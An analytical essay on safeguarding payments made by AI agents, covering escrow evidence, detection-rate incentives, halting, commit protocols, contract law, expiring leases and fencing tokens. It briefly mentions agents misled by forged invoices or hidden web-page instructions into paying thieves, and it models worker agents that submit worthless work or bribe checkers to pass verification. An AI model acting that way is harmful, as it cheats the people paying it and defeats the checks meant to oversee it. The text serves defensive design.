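The hash on Masumi is a fixed record of what the seller claims to have delivered. If the buyer receives a different file, the hashes won't match, and the buyer has grounds for a dispute. But a matching hash doesn't show that the work is good, since even an empty spreadsheet has a hash. Abbababa, another escrow for agents, has the same limitation. Its documentation, *Settlement Layer*, lists as acceptable "proof" the hash of a delivered file, of a signed statement or of any other verifiable commitment.

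In the Agentic Settlement Protocol of Mohammadkhani and colleagues, each offer specifies one of four levels of evidence strength. The level determines what triggers payment and how long the buyer has to challenge it.

| Level | What triggers payment | Challenge window | Typical purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (deterministic) | An outcome the blockchain can verify | None | Blockchain assets, some digital goods |
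| C (data commitment) | A receipt from the connector, with its hash on the blockchain | Short, such as 24 hours | Shipped orders, confirmed appointments, travel |
| A (attested) | The seller's signed statement, with no record that others can check | Medium, such as 72 hours | On-site services, custom orders, invoices |
| S (subjective) | The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling | Freelance work, services that depend on quality |

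Level D needs no objection window because a program can check the outcome itself, so an honest worker can get paid without anyone having to treat silence as consent. Sun and colleagues tested this in an extension to ERC-8183 that lets the worker call the checking program directly. The program paid for all 64 correct outputs while the operator was silent. It rejected all 128 faulty cases, 64 with altered input evidence and 64 with a changed output hash. When payment depended on approval from a designated address, without such a check, the worker was paid in all 128 faulty cases.

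At level C, the connector's signed receipt includes details such as an order number and a ticket number. According to Mohammadkhani and colleagues, the receipt's hash shows that the connector claimed, at a particular time, that the airline's system had reported issuing the ticket, and it prevents anyone from changing that claim later. It doesn't show that the ticket exists, because the hash would look no different if the connector had invented the ticket number.

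To check a receipt, the buyer has to retrieve the ticket from the airline and compare the two. If the receipt is false, it is evidence against the operator, which runs the connector and must pay the refund from its own pool. Direct proof would require the airline's own signature, which almost no booking system offers today. At Level A, the buyer has even less to check. A plumber's signed statement that the job is finished is only the plumber's word, so the buyer gets more time to dispute it.

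Levels C and A also pay the seller before the challenge window closes, so a buyer who disputes the payment has to get the money back from the seller or, failing that, from the operator's pool. On Masumi, the disputed money is still in escrow.

Level S payments wait for a response from the buyer or an arbiter. If neither responds before the hold expires, the buyer can reclaim the money. The 1,000-dollar job would probably be Level S, because its value depends on quality. Even a protocol that treats silence as acceptance for parcels and flights doesn't do so for freelance work.

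*ADRP* (2026), a draft specification for disputes between agents, makes a similar distinction. Code can settle a dispute about which actions an agent took, but deciding whether those actions met the principal's instructions requires either an arbitrator or machine-readable acceptance criteria that the parties set beforehand.

### How often someone has to catch bad work

A dishonest worker can exploit the rule by submitting something worthless that costs nothing to produce. Let *q* be the chance that someone catches this and objects successfully within the window. The worker then gets nothing with probability *q* and 1,000 dollars otherwise, so its expected gain is

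(1 − *q*) × 1,000.

Honest work gains the worker 400 dollars. Cheating is no better than honesty only if (1 − *q*) × 1,000 ≤ 400, which means *q* must be at least 0.6. If clients catch half of all worthless deliveries, a cheat still expects 500 dollars, or 100 more than an honest worker. (This leaves out reputation and future business, which would lower the threshold.)

In general, *q* must be at least the cost of honest work divided by its price. If the job cost 900 dollars to do, *q* would have to be at least 0.9. Workers with the highest costs would lose the most from an unfair refund, but they would also save the most by skipping the work.

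If a client's agent is running during 95 percent of windows, inspects 80 percent of deliveries when it is running, and recognises 80 percent of the worthless ones it inspects, *q* is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.61, which is barely enough to deter cheating. If the agent is running during only 90 percent of windows, *q* falls to about 0.58 and cheating pays.

A longer window raises *q* only if someone uses the extra time. The marketplace dealwork.ai used to pay agents as soon as they marked a job complete. Its *Per-Contract Auto-Release Windows* explains that clients can now choose a delay of 24, 48 or 72 hours or seven days. It suggests using the delay to run automated tests that open a dispute if the work fails, but gives no figures on how often such tests catch bad work.

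### PACT's objection to the clock

Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, argues that payment should not be released just because time has passed. PACT is one person's experimental proposal, posted as an Internet-Draft (a working document) to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and has not endorsed it. In the first version, of July 2026, Sharma had the escrow pay on delivery and relied on a challenge window to catch cheats. After a critical review, Sharma changed the default in the second version, of 4 September, so that payment requires a pass verdict from a verifier independent of both sides.

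PACT still permits payment when a window closes, but the contract must declare a minimum probability that someone will detect bad work, prove it and get a ruling in time. The service that holds the money must refuse the contract if that probability is too low for the sums involved. Sharma starts from the condition under which honesty is the worker's best choice:

*q* × ((*P* − *E*) + *B*) ≥ *C*.

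Here *P* is the price, *E* is any amount paid before the verdict, *B* is the worker's bond and *C* is the cost of honest work. With no early payment and no bond, the running example gives *q* × 1,000 ≥ 600, which is the threshold of 0.6 again. An early payment of 300 dollars would leave only 700 to withhold from a cheat, and *q* would have to be at least 600/700, or about 0.86. (A bond lowers the threshold.)

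The service can't see the worker's costs, so Sharma has it assume they could be as high as the price. For a job without a bond, this raises the required *q* from 0.6 to 1, so somebody has to check every delivery. In the draft's example, the price is 180 dollars in stablecoins, and even with an 18-dollar bond from the worker, the contract requires a detection rate of about 91 percent.

Sharma estimates that checking every delivery is practical if a check costs a small fraction of a percent of the job's price, and that sampling makes sense at about one percent. Above roughly ten percent, or 100 dollars in the running example, outsiders would have no financial reason to check. The tests have to be hard to pass with almost no work. If a data job requires only that the returned rows be correct, a worker could pass by returning one correct row out of millions, so PACT also requires a completeness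 test.

*TessPay* (2026) has a similar aim. Its escrow pays only when cryptographic evidence of the work meets conditions set in advance.

The main weakness of PACT's rule is that *q* is declared rather than measured. A contract that promises to check every delivery can list a *q* of 1, but if the test misses one bad delivery in five, the true *q* is 0.8 however often the test runs. Sharma knew of no service exchanging contracts under the draft, and presented it as an experiment that would fail if the condition proved unworkable at real prices and checking costs.

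### Why clients stop checking

Clients may stop inspecting work because workers are honest. Suppose an inspection costs 50 dollars and always detects worthless work, and each detection saves the client 1,000 dollars. Inspection is then worth the cost only if more than one delivery in 20 is worthless. If workers cheat less often than that, a client trying to limit its costs stops inspecting, so *q* falls to zero and cheating becomes profitable again.

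Economists call this the verifier's dilemma. *opML* (2024), a design for machine-learning services whose results stand unless someone disputes them, shows that in the only stable outcome of such a game, workers sometimes cheat and clients sometimes check. With the numbers above, five percent of deliveries would be worthless and clients would inspect 60 percent of all deliveries. The market with 95 good deliveries in 100 can therefore exist, but only while clients inspect most of what they receive.

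*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) shows that no fixed reward for catching cheats is enough to keep people checking, because once cheating is rare enough, the expected reward no longer covers the cost of checking. If the reward is large, a cheat could also have an accomplice report the fraud and collect the money. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) works out how high the reward must be to attract honest checkers and how low it must stay so that a cheat with accomplices still loses.

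Sharma adds that a cheating worker can bribe whoever discovers the fraud. A worker about to lose 1,000 dollars would pay almost that much for silence, so a reward of 100 dollars is too small to prevent the bribe. PACT therefore gives the full reward to everyone who finds the fraud independently, which makes bribery more expensive. It also lets the client file a challenge and forbids contracts from relying on outside challengers alone.

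Compulsory random checks avoid the problem because the checker doesn't choose whether to look. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) shows that frequent enough checks can make honesty the best choice. For the running job, a perfect test would have to cover at least 60 percent of deliveries. PACT offers a version in which the client commits to a secret number before delivery, and the draw combines that number with a commitment to the delivered work, so neither side can steer the selection.

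### When the client's agent has crashed

These figures hold only if somebody can object. If the client's agent crashes before the delivery and stays down until the window closes, and nobody else is watching, *q* is zero. An honest worker still gains 400 dollars, and the client has good work when its agent restarts. A worker that submits an empty file gains the full 1,000 dollars, which is 600 dollars more than it would have gained by doing the job, and the client loses 1,000 dollars.

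The client's agent can crash occasionally and still deter cheating if the worker can't tell when it is down. Suppose the client catches 90 percent of worthless deliveries while its agent is running. If the agent is down for the whole window in one job out of ten, the average *q* is 0.81, well above the 0.6 needed for deterrence. Deterrence fails only when the agent misses more than a third of its windows. But a worker that asks the client's agent a question and gets no reply for hours may guess that nobody is watching. It can then cheat on that job alone, and a high average *q* won't deter it.

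Short windows make a missed objection more likely. Abbababa's *Disputes* sets a default window of five minutes, and an AI model judges any dispute in about 30 seconds. An agent that takes ten minutes to restart could miss the whole window, however good the judge is.

The client can reduce the risk by letting something other than its agent object. On Masumi, the refund request goes through the buyer's node and needs only the job's identifier and the name of the network, so a separate monitoring program with access to the node could make the request while the agent was down. The monitor would still have to tell good work from bad. If it objected to every delivery during an outage, it would protect the client's money, but honest workers would have to contest the objections to get paid.

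PACT's independent verifier can test the work while the client is offline, so the check doesn't depend on the client's agent. Random sampling may still depend on it if the only copy of the client's secret number was on the machine that crashed. But the verifier can crash too. If a contract names a verifier, Sharma requires the verdict to carry that verifier's signature, and the draft specifies no outcome if the verdict never comes. A finished job would then stay in the "delivered" state with the 1,000 dollars still locked in escrow.

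## Stop everything and wait for a person

This default locks money on purpose. The agent stops and moves nothing until the principal, or someone the principal has named, decides what happens next. The case for halting is strongest when nobody is sure what has already happened.

### When a delay costs less than a mistake

Suppose the client's agent sends a payment of 1,000 dollars and crashes before any confirmation arrives. After a restart, it can't tell whether the payment went through. If it pays again and the first payment did go through, the client loses another 1,000 dollars, assuming the recipient won't return it. If it waits and the first payment failed, the client loses only what the delay costs. With *p* as the chance that the first payment went through and *c* as the cost of the delay, waiting is cheaper when

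*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If the delay would cost 20 dollars, waiting is cheaper whenever *p* is above about 2 percent. If it would cost 300 dollars, perhaps because a supplier would cancel the order, *p* has to be above about 23 percent.

Halting also limits the damage when the agent works correctly but someone has deceived it. A forged invoice or a hidden instruction on a web page might lead an agent to start paying a thief. If the payment is interrupted, an agent that finishes interrupted tasks by default would send the money, while one that halts would leave it where it is until a person has checked the payment.

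The last argument for waiting is that rules can only account for the losses their designers thought of. A client may have ordered the 1,000-dollar job for a Thursday meeting that isn't recorded in the escrow contract. If the meeting moves to Tuesday, the work might be worthless, or the client might pay extra for half of it by Monday night.

Sometimes a program can resolve the doubt by checking before it acts. In the Agentic Settlement Protocol, Mohammadkhani and colleagues forbid the operator to resend an order that has timed out until it has checked the hold with the booking system. If the ticket exists, the operator captures the payment. If the seat is still only on hold, the operator may repeat the order before the issuing deadline. If the hold is gone, the operator returns the money.

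If the booking system can't return a clear result, the operator keeps checking until the issuing deadline and then refunds the buyer anyway. The refund is a guess, because the airline may have issued the ticket just before its system went down, leaving the buyer with both the ticket and the money. A person who phoned the airline might have found this out.

### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit, a database protocol, is the classic example of a system that stays safe by waiting. It makes several computers either all carry out a transaction or all cancel it. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes a version with one coordinator and any number of participants. Suppose a coordinator is booking a flight and a hotel room for a principal who wants both or neither. The protocol, slightly simplified, works as follows.

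1. The coordinator asks the airline's system and the hotel's system to prepare.
2. Each system that is willing writes its promise to disk and replies that it is prepared. Before this point it could still cancel on its own.
3. If both have promised, the coordinator records a decision to commit and tells them. If a reply is missing for too long, it tells them to cancel.
4. Both systems carry out the decision.

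If the coordinator crashes after both systems have promised, the hotel can't safely release the room, because the coordinator may have already told the airline to go ahead. It can't safely confirm the room either, because the coordinator may have decided to cancel. Asking the airline doesn't help if the airline is waiting too. As Gray and Lamport explain, the participants can't learn the decision until someone repairs the coordinator.

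*Performance of Short-Commit in Extreme Database Environment* (2011) notes that a prepared participant holds its data resources for as long as the failure lasts. In the example, the hotel can't sell the room to anyone else while it waits. The principal never gets a flight without a hotel, but the protocol sets no limit on the wait, so it doesn't meet Herlihy and colleagues' requirement that no asset stay in escrow forever.

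The protocol also depends on Gray and Lamport's assumption that a failed process stops and "does not forget its state". AI agents can fail more severely. Lobstar Wilde, the trading agent that gave away its whole balance, forgot its state. An agent whose provider has closed its account may never restart, which would leave the hotel waiting for a decision that nobody can announce.

Three-phase commit adds a round of messages, which *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) presents as the solution to blocking. In the book's account, the coordinator first collects the votes, then tells everyone to get ready to commit, and gives the final order only after everyone has acknowledged that message.

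Gray and Lamport had found no existing non-blocking protocol with a complete algorithm proven to meet a clear standard of correctness. These protocols usually appoint a new coordinator when the first one fails, but if the first was only slow, the participants may receive orders from both at once. Gray and Lamport's own protocol, Paxos Commit, uses 2*F* + 1 coordinators and keeps working as long as *F* + 1 of them do, so five coordinators can survive the loss of two. Two-phase commit is the special case where *F* is zero.

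A freeze that only one person can lift has the same weakness as a single coordinator.

### A correct refusal that costs a deposit

Even when the person is available, stopping can be expensive. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case about renting a flat. A tenant permits an agent to pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and to send the documents that the application requires. Paying the deposit takes the flat off the market, but the tenant forfeits the money if the application isn't completed.

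The tenant's agent pays the deposit and hands the paperwork to the letting agency's agent. The agency's agent then demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric identification, because of an outdated permission or a malicious instruction. A security monitor detects that this goes beyond what the tenant allowed and stops the whole process. The tenant loses the deposit, has no flat and receives a generic error message.

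The monitor prevented an improper disclosure, which counts as success by the usual standards of computer security, but Bhatia and Neuman argue that a correct refusal is still a failure if it leaves the user stranded. One objection is that a tenant applying in person could have lost the deposit in the same way. They reply that a person could have negotiated with the agency, complained to a manager, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy, whereas the monitor made that choice for the tenant without asking.

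For steps that can be reversed, Bhatia and Neuman would attach a compensating action to the permission itself. But no later step in the software can recover a forfeited deposit, so they propose that the system consult the user before it aborts, with a short summary of what it has completed, what it has undone, what is pending and what is irreversible. The summary might include, for example, a 300 dollar deposit and the agency's six in the morning deadline for the documents.

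| Heading | What the tenant sees |
|---|---|
| Completed | Paid a 300-dollar deposit; the flat is off the market |
| Undone | Nothing |
| Pending | The application, which needs documents by 6:00 |
| Irreversible | The deposit, if the application fails; any data sent to the agency |

The tenant could then ask the agency for its normal list of documents, send the extra data, or give up the 300 dollars. An audit log might contain the same facts, but Bhatia and Neuman point out that such logs serve investigators months later, not a user who has to decide quickly.

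The summary needs at least one more heading, for steps whose outcome is unknown. If the agent had sent the deposit but received no confirmation, listing it as completed or pending could mislead the tenant into losing the flat or paying twice. The agent in the rental case was still running when the monitor stopped it, so it could write the summary. A crashed agent can't explain what it was doing, so the wallet or the monitor would need to keep its own record of each step.

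Bhatia and Neuman warn that stopping too often for confirmation trains users to approve everything. They cite research on browser security warnings as evidence that people don't reliably heed them. They would make the system more cautious the harder an action is to reverse, so in the rental case it should have asked its questions before paying the deposit. Their argument rests on one hypothetical case, and they haven't tested the summary on users.

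### When nobody is awake

Suppose the monitor stops the process at two in the morning and sends a summary to the tenant's phone. The tenant wakes up at seven, but the application lapsed at six and the deposit is gone. Bhatia and Neuman list users being asleep or offline among the problems they can't yet solve. They also don't know how to simplify a summary when there are too many agents for any one person to follow the chain in time.

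At six o'clock the tenant suffers one of the two losses even if nobody has chosen which. A rule to wait for a person therefore needs a second default for when the person doesn't answer. In the rental case, refusing the documents is probably the better default, since it costs 300 dollars at most and nobody can take back biometric data once the agency has it. If the agent were instead waiting for approval to pay a 50-dollar insurance premium due at midnight, paying it would usually be safer than letting the policy lapse.

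The principal can also answer some questions in advance. The tenant's agent could ask for the full list of documents before paying the deposit, while the tenant can still walk away for free. The tenant could also leave a standing instruction never to send biometric data, even if that means losing the deposit. Neither precaution covers unforeseen demands, which were the main reason for involving a person.

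A company can name several people who may lift a freeze. Suppose each of three people is reachable within an hour 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The company could then get a decision within an hour about 99 percent of the time if any one of them can decide, and about 90 percent of the time if two have to agree. Colleagues in the same city tend to sleep at the same time, so the true figures would be lower unless the three work in different time zones.

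### What the principal still owes

Halting an agent stops its messages and payments but doesn't suspend its contracts. If a client's agent has hired a worker for 1,000 dollars and the client then freezes the agent, the worker can keep working and expect to be paid.

In the United States, the basic text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states to enact. It covers "electronic agents", which are programs that start or answer transactions without review by an individual. According to the commissioners' notes, a program's actions bind the person who uses it, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. Under Minnesota's version of the rule, the Minnesota Legislature's *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did,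 so a principal can't escape a contract just because it didn't know its agent was agreeing to one.

The Act has no rule for an agent that makes a contract and then stops. Its drafters wanted to remove obstacles to electronic trade and left the substance of contract law alone, so ordinary contract law decides whether a missed payment or delivery is a breach and whether anything excuses it.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting addresses non-performance more directly. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions according to whatever procedure the parties have agreed. If they haven't agreed on one, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under Article 10, a party can't avoid the legal consequences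 of breaking a rule solely because it used an automated system. The guide extends this to failing to perform a contract, so an agent's crash is not by itself a defence.

The crash might still matter under other law, because the guide leaves in place national rules on mistake and force majeure (events outside a party's control). A principal whose agent went down in a regional power failure would presumably have a better case than one that forgot to pay its hosting bill, but the Model Law doesn't settle either case.

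Article 8 of the Model Law, an optional provision, stops the other party from relying on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. This would help a principal whose agent ordered 10,000 chairs for a small office. It is much harder to apply to an agent that has gone silent, because there is no action to disown. The Model Law also has no legal force until a country enacts it.

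Businesses could fill the gap in their own contracts, but the most relevant model terms don't yet do so. These terms appear in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft written for the European Law Institute, which has not adopted it. Under the draft, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. Some versions let a party disown an unexpected outcome, but one of these applies only if the party gives prompt notice. A principal that has frozen its agent and isn't reading the agent's messages could easily fail to give notice in time.

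The draft has no term covering an agent that stops, and one of its options could make recovery harder. That option lets the parties list the systems each side may use and agree that using any other system is a breach. A principal whose agent crashed could then breach the contract by using an unlisted agent to finish the job on time.

#### Authority that has ended without notice

Suppose the client withdraws its agent's authority at 10:00, and at 10:05 the agent accepts an offer from a worker who doesn't know about the withdrawal. The US Act doesn't specify whether the client is bound. It attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", and leaves the rest to the circumstances and other law.

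The Model Law is no clearer. To identify the person who uses a system, the guide suggests considering who deployed it, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. It doesn't say whether a client that withdrew permission five minutes ago is still using the system. UNCITRAL deliberately left unchanged the law of agency, which governs people who act for others.

In common-law countries, that law often protects an outsider who reasonably believes that an agent still has authority. Judges developed this principle, called apparent authority, for human agents, but both texts treat software as a tool of its user. A court would have to decide how far the principle applies to software. The worker in the example has a good argument, since nothing it could see had changed.

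The parties can settle the question beforehand, because Article 7 gives priority to the procedure they agree on. Their contract might provide that the agent's signed messages bind the client until the worker receives notice that the agent's authority has ended.

A valid digital signature doesn't prove that an agent had legal authority to act. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone had validly granted that authority. They propose a legal registry of AI agents to close this gap.

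#### Refunds after the escrow has closed

A payment can be final in software while the seller still owes the buyer money. In the Agentic Settlement Protocol, the escrow accepts refunds for 30 days after capture by default, or longer if the seller's cancellation period is longer. After that it rejects them. Mohammadkhani and colleagues state that this cutoff doesn't end any refund, warranty or consumer right under the law governing the sale. The seller or operator has to pay such a refund outside the protocol.

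The US Act and the Model Law leave a buyer's right to a refund for work that never arrived to contract and consumer law. The US Act does let a person cancel an order in one special case, when they make a mistake while ordering from a machine, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, and the machine gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. To cancel, they must notify the seller promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them.

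A seller that freezes its agent therefore still needs someone to read such notices, and an account a person can use to pay refunds without the agent.

### A pause that can't block refunds

One compromise is to freeze only some movements of money. In the design by Mohammadkhani and colleagues, an administrator can pause new payments into escrow and captures for one kind of token, one seller or the whole contract. The pause can never stop the buyer from reclaiming money once the hold has expired, and anyone may trigger the reclaim on the buyer's behalf.

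This removes the worst feature of an indefinite freeze for the buyer, who no longer has to trust the administrators to end it. Even if they all disappear or forget that they started a pause, the buyer's money still comes back on a known date.

The seller gets no such protection. Suppose an airline issues a ticket at 11:55:20, an hour-long pause on captures begins at 11:56, and the buyer can reclaim the money from 11:59:30. The operator can't capture the payment in time, so the buyer can take the money back and keep the ticket. The operator normally covers a seller's loss from a late capture, but Mohammadkhani and colleagues don't say whether this applies to a deliberate pause.

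The proposed first deployment reduces this risk by delaying most pauses. Two of three keyholders have to approve a pause, which then takes effect 24 hours later. In that time, the operator can capture payments for tickets already issued, and sellers can stop issuing new ones. But the delay makes these pauses too slow to stop a theft that takes ten minutes.

The exception is an emergency pause for a stablecoin that has lost its value, which takes effect at once. Mohammadkhani and colleagues say it blocks only new payments into escrow, which would leave sellers free to collect for work already done. But their certification tests require a pause on a token to block captures too. Blocking captures immediately would expose every seller who had just delivered, so the two descriptions need reconciling before anyone relies on them.

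For the 1,000-dollar job, a pause that outlasts the hold amounts to a refund, even if the worker has already delivered. Extending the hold by the length of the pause would protect the worker, but an endless pause could lock up the client's money again. A designer could instead allow a single extension of, say, 48 hours. The client would still know the longest it might have to wait to recover the money, and the evaluator would have two more days to approve the work if the pause ended in time.

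## Let the agent's authority expire unless it is renewed

A freeze works only if someone notices the trouble and the order to stop gets through, but authority that expires by itself depends on neither. The principal lets the agent spend for, say, ten minutes at a time and renews the permission while all is well. If the agent crashes, drops off the network or stops following instructions, the principal stops renewing and the permission runs out. Because the principal knows when the permission will end, it can work out the most it could lose beforehand.

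The alternative is a permission that lasts until someone revokes it. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a test version of agent wallets on the TON blockchain that works this way. The owner deposits money and registers a key for the agent, which can then spend everything in the wallet until the owner removes the key. TON warns that a misbehaving agent can empty the wallet before the owner reacts, so owners should deposit only what they can afford to lose.

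Withdrawing an agent's authority can also fail because the message doesn't arrive. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, points out that a service usually has to contact a central authority to learn that someone has cancelled a credential. If the network is down, the service keeps accepting the credential until it expires, which takes 15 to 60 minutes for common access tokens.

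### A dead-man's switch as a program

A dead-man's switch acts when an expected signal fails to arrive. Spark's *Dead Man's Switch*, a glossary entry about passing on cryptocurrency after death, gives a simple smart contract that stores four things: the owner, the beneficiary, the time of the last check-in and a timeout. The owner can check in at any time, which resets the clock. The beneficiary can take the whole balance once

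current time > last check-in + timeout.

If the owner last checked in on 1 March and the timeout is 90 days, the beneficiary can collect after 30 May. If the owner checks in after that date but before the beneficiary claims the money, the owner keeps everything.

If an inheritance switch triggers by mistake, the owner loses the assets while still alive. Spark lists hospital stays, travel without internet access and forgotten check-ins as possible causes. Most switches therefore use intervals of three to twelve months and send reminders before they act. An agent that spends money every minute needs a far shorter timeout, which would be reckless if each missed signal gave the money to someone else.

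A switch that only withdraws permission can use a short timeout because the money stays with the principal.

| | Inheritance switch | Expiring spending permission |
|---|---|---|
| Last check-in | The owner's latest sign of life | The latest renewal |
| Timeout | Months | Seconds or minutes |
| Who may act afterwards | The beneficiary | The principal |
| What they may do | Take the assets | Use the money or issue a new permission |
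| Cost of a false alarm | The owner loses the assets | The agent's work stops until renewal |

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) applies the second kind to agents that run large computing jobs. Each process needs a short lease, which the system grants only in response to a fresh signed heartbeat reporting that the machine is intact. When the lease lapses, a supervising program pauses the process. The process continues from where it stopped when a new lease arrives. If the machine reports tampering, the supervising program kills the process.

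Either the agent or its principal can check in to renew the agent's authority. A check-in from the agent proves only that it is running. Lobstar Wilde was running when it gave away its whole balance, so this kind of check-in would have renewed its authority. If the principal has to check in instead, it can let the authority of a misbehaving agent expire, provided it notices the problem. But a crash on the principal's side would also cut off an agent that is working properly.

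### Leases and the two clocks

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the lease to computing as a way to keep copies of files consistent. A workstation that reads a file from a server receives a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time it can reuse its copy without checking with the server, and the server allows no changes to the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change.

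The same arrangement works for a payment. While an agent holds the lease on an order, the principal's wallet does not authorise anyone else to pay for it. Once the lease ends, the wallet can authorise a replacement agent without a message from the first one.

This is safe only if the first agent stops before the wallet authorises the second. The agent must therefore count its lease as ending earlier than the wallet does, for two reasons. The grant takes time to arrive, and the two clocks may disagree. In slightly simplified form, Gray and Cheriton give the holder's usable time as

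*t*_c = max(0, *t*_s − *m* − ε).

Here *t*_s is the length of the lease on the grantor's clock, *m* is the time needed to send, deliver and read the grant, and ε is the allowance for clock error. Suppose the wallet grants a ten-minute lease at 12:00:00, the message takes two seconds, and the clocks may differ by five seconds. The agent then has 600 − 2 − 5 = 593 seconds. It receives the grant at 12:00:02 and must stop by 12:09:55, five seconds before the lease ends on the wallet's clock. If the delay and the clock allowance add up to more than the length of the lease, the agent has no usable time.

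Clock errors are dangerous only if the wallet's clock runs fast or the agent's runs slow, because the wallet may then authorise a second agent before the first agent's clock shows that its lease has expired. The opposite errors make the agent stop too early, so it needs some extra renewals.

The server that grants the leases can crash too. Gray and Cheriton note that it must still honour the leases it granted before the crash. The easiest way is to store only the length of the longest lease it has ever granted and wait that long after restarting. A wallet that grants ten-minute leases would need to wait ten minutes after a restart before authorising a replacement agent.

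Shorter leases free the money sooner but need more renewals. Gray and Cheriton found that on one file system, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it was when the system checked every time. Longer leases reduced it only slightly more.

### An agent that wakes up late

An agent can't always stop when its authority expires. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a lease, freezes until after the lease has expired, and then resumes as if no time had passed. Programs freeze for ordinary reasons, such as pausing to free memory, and these pauses have sometimes lasted minutes.

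Checking the lease just before paying doesn't solve this, because the freeze can come between the check and the payment. The payment message may also arrive late. Kleppmann cites an incident at the software company GitHub in which the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds.

The remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases with each new lease. Kleppmann illustrates this with two programs writing to a file. With two agents paying a supplier 1,000 dollars, the token works as follows.

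1. Agent A receives a lease with the number 33, confirms that the lease is valid, and freezes.
2. The lease expires. The wallet gives agent B a lease with the number 34.
3. B pays the supplier, and the wallet records that it has processed a payment numbered 34.
4. A wakes up and sends its own payment with the number 33. The wallet refuses it because 33 is lower than 34.

The wallet's check works regardless of why A was late or whether A's clock was right, but it depends on the order of events. If A wakes after B has received its lease but before B has paid, the highest number the wallet has processed is still lower than 34, so the wallet accepts A's payment. B then pays too, and the supplier gets 2,000 dollars. For payments, the wallet should refuse the old number as soon as it issues the new one, and B should check what the wallet has already paid before sending anything.

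The check has to happen where the money moves. A bank that doesn't check the numbers would accept A's late payment, so the principal has to route both agents' payments through a wallet that does. etcd, a system that programs use to share data and locks, comes with a small demonstration in which a client with an expired lease tries to write to storage, and the storage rejects the write because the client's token is outdated.

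*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on AI agents that control lights, speakers and a television in a home. Each lease specifies the agent, the device, the permitted action, an expiry time and the version of the shared records the decision was based on. In one test, the researchers restarted an agent, which then repeated an earlier command under its old lease. The system refused the command, and the agent had to read the current records and request a new lease. Across the trials, the system rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections. The prototype had only four agents and about ten devices, and the researchers assumed that agents might crash but wouldn't try to cheat.

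### The ceiling on the loss

Suppose a wallet lets an agent spend at most *r* dollars a minute under a lease of *L* minutes, and needs *d* minutes after the lease ends to make the cut-off effective. In the worst case, the principal loses contact just after renewing the lease. The agent can then spend for *L* + *d* more minutes, but never more than the balance *B*. The most it can spend is therefore

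min(*B*, *r* × (*L* + *d*)).

If an agent can spend 50 dollars a minute, a ten-minute lease with two minutes of delay limits its spending to 50 × 12, or 600 dollars, unless the lease is renewed. If the wallet holds only 400 dollars, the limit is 400. Without an expiry, the same agent could spend 24,000 dollars while its principal slept for eight hours, if the wallet held that much.

A principal can start from the loss it will accept and work backwards to the length of the lease. To keep the ceiling at 300 dollars, *L* + *d* has to be six minutes, so with a two-minute delay the lease can last four minutes. Shortening the lease to one minute would lower the ceiling only to 150 dollars, because the delay alone accounts for 100. Once the lease is short enough, making the cut-off faster helps more than shortening the lease further.

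In the formula, *r* must be a limit that the wallet enforces, because an agent that normally spends 50 dollars a minute may spend much more after it fails. A limit of 3,000 dollars an hour is weaker than one of 50 dollars a minute, although both allow the same average spending. If the hourly limit resets at noon and the principal loses contact at 11:55, the agent can spend 3,000 dollars before noon and another 3,000 just after, all within one ten-minute lease. *B* is not a ceiling if the wallet automatically refills from the principal's bank account.

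The agent's commitments need a limit too. An agent that signs a one-year contract at 500 dollars a month has committed its principal to 6,000 dollars, even if only the first payment falls within the lease. The wallet would have to count the full amount against the agent's limit at signing, but a contract that the agent accepts by email never passes through the wallet.

### Permissions passed to other agents

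The ceiling of 600 dollars applies only if there is a single agent. Suppose the agent has given each of four sub-agents its own permission to spend 50 dollars a minute for an hour. If contact fails just after that, each sub-agent can spend for 62 minutes, or 3,100 dollars. The five agents together can spend 13,000 dollars.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agent credentials tied to secure hardware, requires a sub-agent's permission to end no later than its parent's and to cover no additional actions or services. In the example, this would cut each sub-agent's limit to 600 dollars, but the five could still spend 3,000 in total, because each limit is valid on its own. To keep the total at 600, all five agents have to draw on one shared limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that track shared limits and withdrawn permissions across delegated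 agents for this purpose.

Renewals also have to reach the sub-agents without giving them a way to outlive the parent. In Deochake's design, the parent signs a new heartbeat every few seconds, and a sub-agent has to attach a recent one to each request. The service receiving the request checks the signature and the heartbeat's age against its own clock, without contacting anyone. When the parent stops, its last heartbeat grows old, and every sub-agent below it loses access within

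*W*_max + Δ_h + ε,

where *W*_max is the greatest age the service accepts, Δ_h is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the clock error. With values of 30, 10 and 1 seconds, the limit is 41 seconds. At 50 dollars a minute, one sub-agent could spend about 34 dollars in that time, against 3,000 dollars with an access token that lasts an hour.

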